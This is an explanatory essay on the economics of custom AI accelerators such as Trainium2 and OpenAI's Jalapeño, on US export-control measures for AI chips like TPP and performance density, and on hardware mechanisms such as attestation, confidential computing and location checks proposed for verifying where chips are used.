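Amazon said in February 2026 that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch, estimates that each costs about $4,000. A Trainium2 has about 66% of an H100's arithmetic rate. If an H100 costs $25,000 and the rest of the server adds $10,000 per chip for both, each Trainium2 saves about $9,100 compared with buying the same arithmetic rate in H100s. At that rate, Amazon would recover IBS's estimated 5 nm design cost after 48,000 chips. If a Trainium2 did only half an H100's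 work, break-even would take 125,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number Amazon said it had deployed.

Amazon's success is less secure than these numbers make it look, because Anthropic is the only large outside user of its chips, according to SemiAnalysis (cited by Epoch). Trainium2 revenue grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as Anthropic's new data centres came online.

Other programmes have done worse. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta scrapped an early inference chip after a disappointing small-scale test and ordered billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA GPUs in 2022. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes have still not succeeded despite years of work, and conclude that cost is only part of the problem. Their assessment of the programmes is too harsh on Meta's chips for recommendation models, but fair enough for large generative models.

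A weak partner can also delay a project. Marvell, an American chip company, designed Trainium2 with Amazon but took much too long and had trouble with the layer that connects the dies, so Alchip had to help. Patel and colleagues say that Marvell lost the Trainium3 contract as a result. They also report that the defect rate was falling more slowly than expected on the version of TSMC's 3 nm process used for Trainium3, which forced some designers to revise their chips or wait.

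### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the network chips, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Each package has one compute die and 216 gibibytes of HBM4 with a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second. At 4-bit precision, it does 13,400 trillion operations per second, so its ridge point is about 870 operations per byte, less than half of Rubin's.

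Each group of cores has fast access to its own slice of the HBM, and a separate network combines results from different groups. Jalapeño's cores, unlike those of most custom chips, have caches and can run instructions out of order, as a CPU does. Shan and colleagues explain that this design avoids fixed delays that slow down small batches, but makes it harder to predict when data will arrive.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems on three open models. These figures use the chips' rated power, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the GPUs. Multiplying by those ratings gives the output per package:

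| Model | Compared with | Output per watt | Output per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.11 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 0.83 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 0.77 times |

The column to use for r depends on what the company is short of. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of power for its data centres, so output per watt matters most to it. For a company short of money, r would be about 0.8 on the two larger models.

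OpenAI supplied the figures, though SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which are easier to serve well than long agent sessions. Rubin is also a better comparison than Blackwell, because OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, will arrive in volume in 2027. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with early results for Rubin and found that the two produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar. Rubin was using speculative decoding and Jalapeño was not, so Jalapeño may still turn out to produce more.

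OpenAI planned to deploy 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators by the end of 2029, starting in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expects only a limited number of systems in 2026. A group of 128 chips with its host computers draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts would take about 80,000 chips. If OpenAI pays roughly what Google pays for Ironwood, that many chips would be enough to break even at r = 0.8 in the on-time case but not in the late one. At 10 gigawatts, or about 8 million chips, NRE would hardly matter. OpenAI also says it will keep deploying NVIDIA's chips widely, for both training and inference.

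### AI as a chip designer

OpenAI attributes much of Jalapeño's fast development to its own models. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that major changes continued until the day the RTL was frozen, and that the matrix unit was 10% smaller than a human-designed baseline. After the chips arrived, AI also helped OpenAI get three models that were not in the original plan running fast within two months. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by OpenAI's experts.

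Google gives a similar account of its eighth-generation TPUs, without figures. ServeTheHome reports that AI models reduced the power use of the TPU 8t and saved area on parts of both the 8t and the 8i, which left room for more cores.

An earlier claim by Google led to a long dispute. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described a reinforcement-learning system that placed a chip's large blocks one at a time. They said it matched or beat human engineers in under six hours, and Google used it on TPUs. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested its own reconstruction of the system and found that older optimisation methods and commercial software usually did as well or better. Google replied that the group had skipped the pre-training on other chips and had used too little computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper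 and let it stand. Google's use of the layouts shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that the best commercial tools would have done worse.

The newer claims have the same weakness, since nobody has also designed Jalapeño or the TPU 8t without AI for comparison. Google took its first TPU from design to deployment in 15 months without such help, though that chip was much simpler. The smaller circuits also save little money directly. The compute dies account for less than 15% of the B200's production cost. On a chip with similar costs, if the matrix engine filled half the die, making it 10% smaller would cut the production cost by less than 1%. Saving time is worth much more, since arriving a year earlier cuts the number of chips needed in the break-even table by more than half.

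## What export controls measure and what could be built into chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules have to define "most powerful" in numbers that an exporter can read from a data sheet, and companies that want to sell accelerators in China have to design for those limits. NVIDIA has responded several times with chips that fall just below them.

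### Total processing performance

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules, defines it as:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bit length of the operation

The formula has a 2 because data sheets count a multiply-add as two operations. TPP is therefore the advertised rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. The bureau uses the highest theoretical rate the maker claims, rather than the speed programs reach, and adds up all the processing units on the chip. It counts only dense rates, which exclude any speedup from skipping zeros. The bit length is that of the longer input, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation counts as an 8-bit operation. If a chip supports several formats, the bureau uses the highest TPP among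 them.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Official TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 10,736 | 20,136 | 10,068 | 20,136 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The H100's TPP at 16 bits is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the result is the same. Rubin's 8-bit rate is 4.4 times its 16-bit rate, so its TPP is nearly nine times the H100's even though it does 16-bit arithmetic only four times as fast.

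The weighting treats a 4-bit operation as worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can do 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. A developer whose model trains almost as well in 4 bits gets up to four times as much arithmetic from a chip with the same score. But without the weighting, a chip with fast 4-bit arithmetic would look four times as powerful even for work that needs 16 bits.

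### Performance density

Buyers could easily get around a limit on TPP alone by buying more, smaller chips. If NVIDIA cut an H100 into quarters, each would have a TPP of only 3,958. In 2023 the bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4, and each quarter would have the same density.

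The applicable area is that of logic dies with non-planar transistors, which nearly all processes from about 16 nm down use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), an exporter counts the whole logic die, including its SRAM, and every level of a stack of logic dies, but not HBM or chiplets with older, planar transistors. For a package of several chiplets, the exporter adds up the areas of those that qualify.

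These were the 2023 limits for data-centre chips going to China:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which could then demand a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which could then demand a licence |

A chip with a total processing performance just under 4,800 needs more than 811 square millimetres of logic, close to the reticle limit, to keep its performance density below 5.92. Extra area lowers the density even if it does no arithmetic, so a designer has a reason to start with a large die and disable much of it.

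Only the 4,800 limit applied to chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and those above it could still qualify for the notice procedure.

### Chips designed around the rules

The 2022 rule had no density limit. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits, one on arithmetic, equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, and one on link speed. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the link limit as 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. NVIDIA's A100 reached both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and NVLink at 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA cut the link speed to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes per second, and called that version the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which still had a TPP more than three times the limit.

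In October 2023 the bureau wrote that some chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It replaced the limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth with limits based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, restricting both the A800 and the H800.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, used the Hopper die again. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its die is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice. But the rule had no limit on memory or links, so NVIDIA gave the chip 96 gigabytes of HBM at 4 terabytes per second and full-speed NVLink.

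| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ridge point at 16 bits | 295 | 37 |
| Most tokens per second for one user, Llama 3 70B at 8 bits | 48 | 57 |

It would take nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in large-batch training. But a single H20 can be faster than an H100 in decode, where memory bandwidth usually sets the speed. In November 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 was more than 20% faster in language-model inference.

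In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 as well. NVIDIA said the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Reuters later reported that the memory bandwidth limit was 1,400 gigabytes per second.

NVIDIA changed its cards for China to fit the export limits. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card from early 2025, has an advertised 4-bit rate of 2,375 trillion operations per second. That figure is for sparse operations. The dense rate is half as high, which gives a TPP of 4,750, just under the limit for such cards. The first version had a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. A second version, released in August 2025, had the same arithmetic rate but only 1,344 gigabytes per second of bandwidth and 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. According to Reuters, the RTX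 Pro 6000D, a workstation card for China, had a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second.

The limits rose again in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, still requires a licence for exports to China and Macau. But it replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, well inside both limits. The MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just fits, so the bureau may have set the limits with that chip in mind.

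Amazon's Trainium3 would also fit by the same arithmetic, with a TPP of 20,136 and a bandwidth of 4,900. But the policy also has conditions that a chip's design alone can't meet. The product had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers, measured in total TPP for that product. A US laboratory with no stake in the sale has to test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.

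### Counting a whole data centre

A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the licence requirement to chips for data centres that supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

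Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An older instruction for licence applications, in the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, calculates an aggregate by adding up the TPP of each chip. On that basis:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips without exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|
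| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |

One Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs, has a TPP of about 10.1 million, so a second rack would exceed the threshold. If TPP depended only on 16-bit arithmetic, 187 Rubin GPUs would fit within the threshold.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that an operator links to share work as a unit. It also applies if a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. Operators already above it have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

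The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

### What each measure misses

Peak arithmetic is the easiest measure to defend for training, since arithmetic limits the speed of large-batch work and the figure is on every data sheet. It indicates little about decode speed, as the H20 showed. It also depends on the designer reporting it honestly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a factory making chips for another company may not be able to work out the chips' performance from the design file. A customer could also order modest dies and have another company combine them into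 a package that exceeds the limits.

The bureau therefore turned to process node and transistor count for chips leaving the factory, because manufacturers can check both. These measures are cruder. For example, Taalas's HC1 has 53 billion transistors, more than the 50 billion that the bureau had earlier treated as one warning sign of a restricted chip, but it can run only one small language model and its adapted versions.

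One argument for limiting memory bandwidth is that decode takes up much of the time in chat services, AI agents and reinforcement learning. But a limit per chip leaves the same gap that performance density closed for arithmetic, because two chips with half the bandwidth each can together read a model as fast as one chip with the full bandwidth, if the links between them are fast enough. The January definition also covers only DRAM, so it doesn't count the SRAM in a Groq 3 LPU, which the chip reads at 150 terabytes per second, 23 times the January limit. Other limits could still apply to the chip, but a designer who wanted fast decode and a low DRAM figure would have a good reason to move memory onto the die.

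Link speed matters most when a job needs thousands of chips. If moving data takes 10% of each training step on H100s and doesn't overlap with the arithmetic, the same traffic takes 2.25 times as long on H800s and makes the step 12.5% longer. This slows training but doesn't prevent it, and developers can reduce the delay, as DeepSeek did by restricting which servers each token could be sent to. Designers can also reduce traffic between packages by putting more silicon in each one. The January rule requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth but doesn't limit it, and its definition excludes traffic between dies in the same package. In the extreme case, one Cerebras wafer does as much 16-bit arithmetic as 16 H100s without any external links between its cores.

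Limiting combined TPP gets closest to what a large training run needs, and it handles mixtures of old and new chips. But TPP is a rate, and a customer can make up for a low rate by running longer. At 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, 757 H100s would need about eight months to do the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Llama 3 70B. A customer could also rent from several unconnected operators, and no operator could detect this by counting its own chips. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves the affected customers.

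A chip designer could respond to a limit on total TPP by removing the faster rates for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. A Rubin limited to its 16-bit rate would have a TPP of 64,000, so an operator could get more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic under the same threshold by installing more chips. That only makes sense for customers who don't use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and there are fewer such customers every year.

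Each measure therefore depends on a guess about which part of a chip will limit future models. Limiting two measures, as the January rule does with TPP and memory bandwidth, is harder to design around than limiting one, but the limits still need revising whenever the balance between training and inference changes.

### Switching parts off

Tests before export can confirm what a chip does, but not where it goes afterwards or who uses it. Some researchers want chips to include circuitry that would help check this. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, argues that AI chips already contain much of the necessary circuitry, because makers added it to protect their firmware and their customers' data.

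The simplest control is to disable part of the chip. The H20 has 78 of the Hopper die's 144 multiprocessors enabled. If each ran as fast as a multiprocessor in the H100, the H20 would do about 585 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It is rated at 148 trillion, about a quarter of that, so NVIDIA must have slowed the tensor cores as well.

Chipmakers already disable defective units, often by blowing fuses on the die, so disabling more units to meet export limits needs almost no new design work. It does waste silicon. The H20, for example, uses the same die as the H100 but provides only 15% of its arithmetic performance. Because fuses are hard to reverse, they are good evidence that a chip will stay within its limits, but they can't be used to determine where the chip is, who owns it or how many other chips are installed with it.

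Software limits are cheaper to change than hardware limits but much easier to defeat. In 2021 NVIDIA sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that was supposed to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 outside programmers had found ways around the limit on later cards too.

### Signed firmware and device keys

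Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages its clock speed, memory and links. Current data-centre GPUs run only firmware that the maker has digitally signed with a private key. A small circuit checks the signature with the matching public key before letting the firmware run. This stops an owner from installing a modified version that removes a limit. The official version can still have bugs, though, and anyone who stole the private key could sign their own firmware. A similar theft happened in 2022, when hackers broke into NVIDIA and published two of its expired certificates for signing Windows software, which criminals used to disguise malware.

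The circuit that checks the signature is part of the root of trust, a small, isolated block that the rest of the chip's security depends on. Since Hopper, each NVIDIA data-centre GPU has also had its own private key, which the maker installs during manufacturing, and a certificate that links the key to NVIDIA. These allow the chip to prove what it is, a process called attestation:

1. A verifier sends the chip a new random number, so that the chip can't reuse an old answer.
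2. The root of trust measures the firmware and settings by computing a short fingerprint of each.
3. It signs the fingerprints and the random number with the chip's private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.

A valid answer is strong evidence that a genuine chip of a particular model is running approved firmware. Because every chip has a different key, an operator can't count one GPU twice. But attestation can't detect a chip that never answers, so it could show that a data centre has at least 85 Rubins, for example, but not that it has no more than 85, as the November threshold would require.

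The circuits take up very little of a die this size, and most of the cost is engineering. The maker has to install keys secretly on the production line, keep its signing keys safe for as long as the chips are in service, and test the security block thoroughly, since a mistake in its permanent code can't be patched. Protection against an owner with a laboratory costs more because it requires sensors or packaging that destroy the key when somebody opens the chip. Customers who only want protection from remote hackers have little reason to pay for that.

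### Encrypted execution

Confidential computing protects data and models while a chip works on them. NVIDIA introduced it on GPUs with the H100. The host CPU runs the customer's program in a protected virtual machine, checks the GPU by attestation and agrees on a temporary key with it. The CPU and GPU encrypt everything they exchange, so the cloud company's staff can't read it. The H100 doesn't encrypt data in its HBM, because reaching it would mean probing the wires inside the package. Blackwell extended the protection to NVLink, and NVIDIA says Rubin covers a whole rack.

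Google offers confidential computing on the TPU 8tx. AMD's server CPUs can encrypt each virtual machine's memory, which may be one reason Google chose them as the system's hosts.

The overhead of encryption depends on how much data crosses the encrypted connections. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured an H100 in 2024 and found that typical language-model requests slowed by less than 7%, with almost no effect on large models and long texts. Faster links need more encryption hardware. A circuit that encrypts 16 bytes per cycle at 2 gigahertz handles 32 gigabytes per second, so one Rubin's NVLink traffic would require roughly 100 of them.

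Encryption makes it harder for a cloud company to see what a customer restricted by export controls is doing. But it could also let a customer prove something about a job without revealing the model, if both sides agreed on a measured program that ran inside the protected area and reported only, say, the number of operations. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a related method in which chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights so that inspectors can later check a developer's account of a training run. Current GPUs don't keep such records, and a fingerprint alone wouldn't reveal what the model was for.

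Someone with physical access can also attack the host. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept memory traffic in Intel and AMD servers. They extracted attestation keys and showed how to make a GPU job appear protected when it was not. Export controls have to work even if the owner is the attacker, a harder case than these features mainly address.

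### Location checks, licences and "no backdoors"

A device key also allows a rough location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China but couldn't distinguish Singapore from Malaysia. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The check needs no new circuits on chips that already have attestation, but somebody has to run enough trusted servers.

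Stronger proposals would have the chip itself enforce a rule. Under offline licensing, a chip would slow down or stop unless its owner regularly loaded a new signed permit. Under a second proposal, called a fixed set, a chip would exchange data at full speed only with approved chips, which would make it hard to build a large cluster from chips sold in small groups. Researchers at RAND examined both proposals in 2024. Neither is a standard feature of current AI chips, although Intel has sold server CPUs with extra functions that a paid licence unlocks.

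Proponents argue that such features would allow more exports, because governments could approve a sale and check later that the chips were still where the buyer said. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips. Two months later, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 had a back door.

NVIDIA replied that its chips had no hidden switches and should not have any. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that such a switch would be a permanent weakness outside the owner's control, and that hackers or hostile governments would eventually find it. He cited the flaws researchers found in the Clipper chip, part of a 1993 US plan to give the government access to encrypted phone calls. He also rejected the comparison with functions that find or erase a lost phone, because the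 phone's owner controls those.

The objection is strongest against remote shutdown. One stolen key or one bug could disable GPUs around the world, including in hospitals and power companies, and foreign buyers would have reason to choose another supplier. Permits could also fail by accident. If each of 10,000 GPUs had to renew a permit daily and one renewal in a million failed, a 54-day training run would have about a 42% chance of at least one failure. That would add little to the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, but a fault that rejected every permit at once would stop the whole cluster.

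Reber's objection is much weaker against a location check that the owner knows about and that can't change how the chip runs. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it was developing optional software for monitoring GPUs, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate their location from network delays. The remaining dispute is over who decides whether a chip uses such a check. Smugglers won't install optional software, so it can help honest owners prove where their chips are but can't find missing ones. If the check were compulsory, a chip that stopped responding would be a reason to investigate, though it might only be broken, in storage or disconnected for security. Having the chip shut itself down would bring back the weakness that Reber describes.
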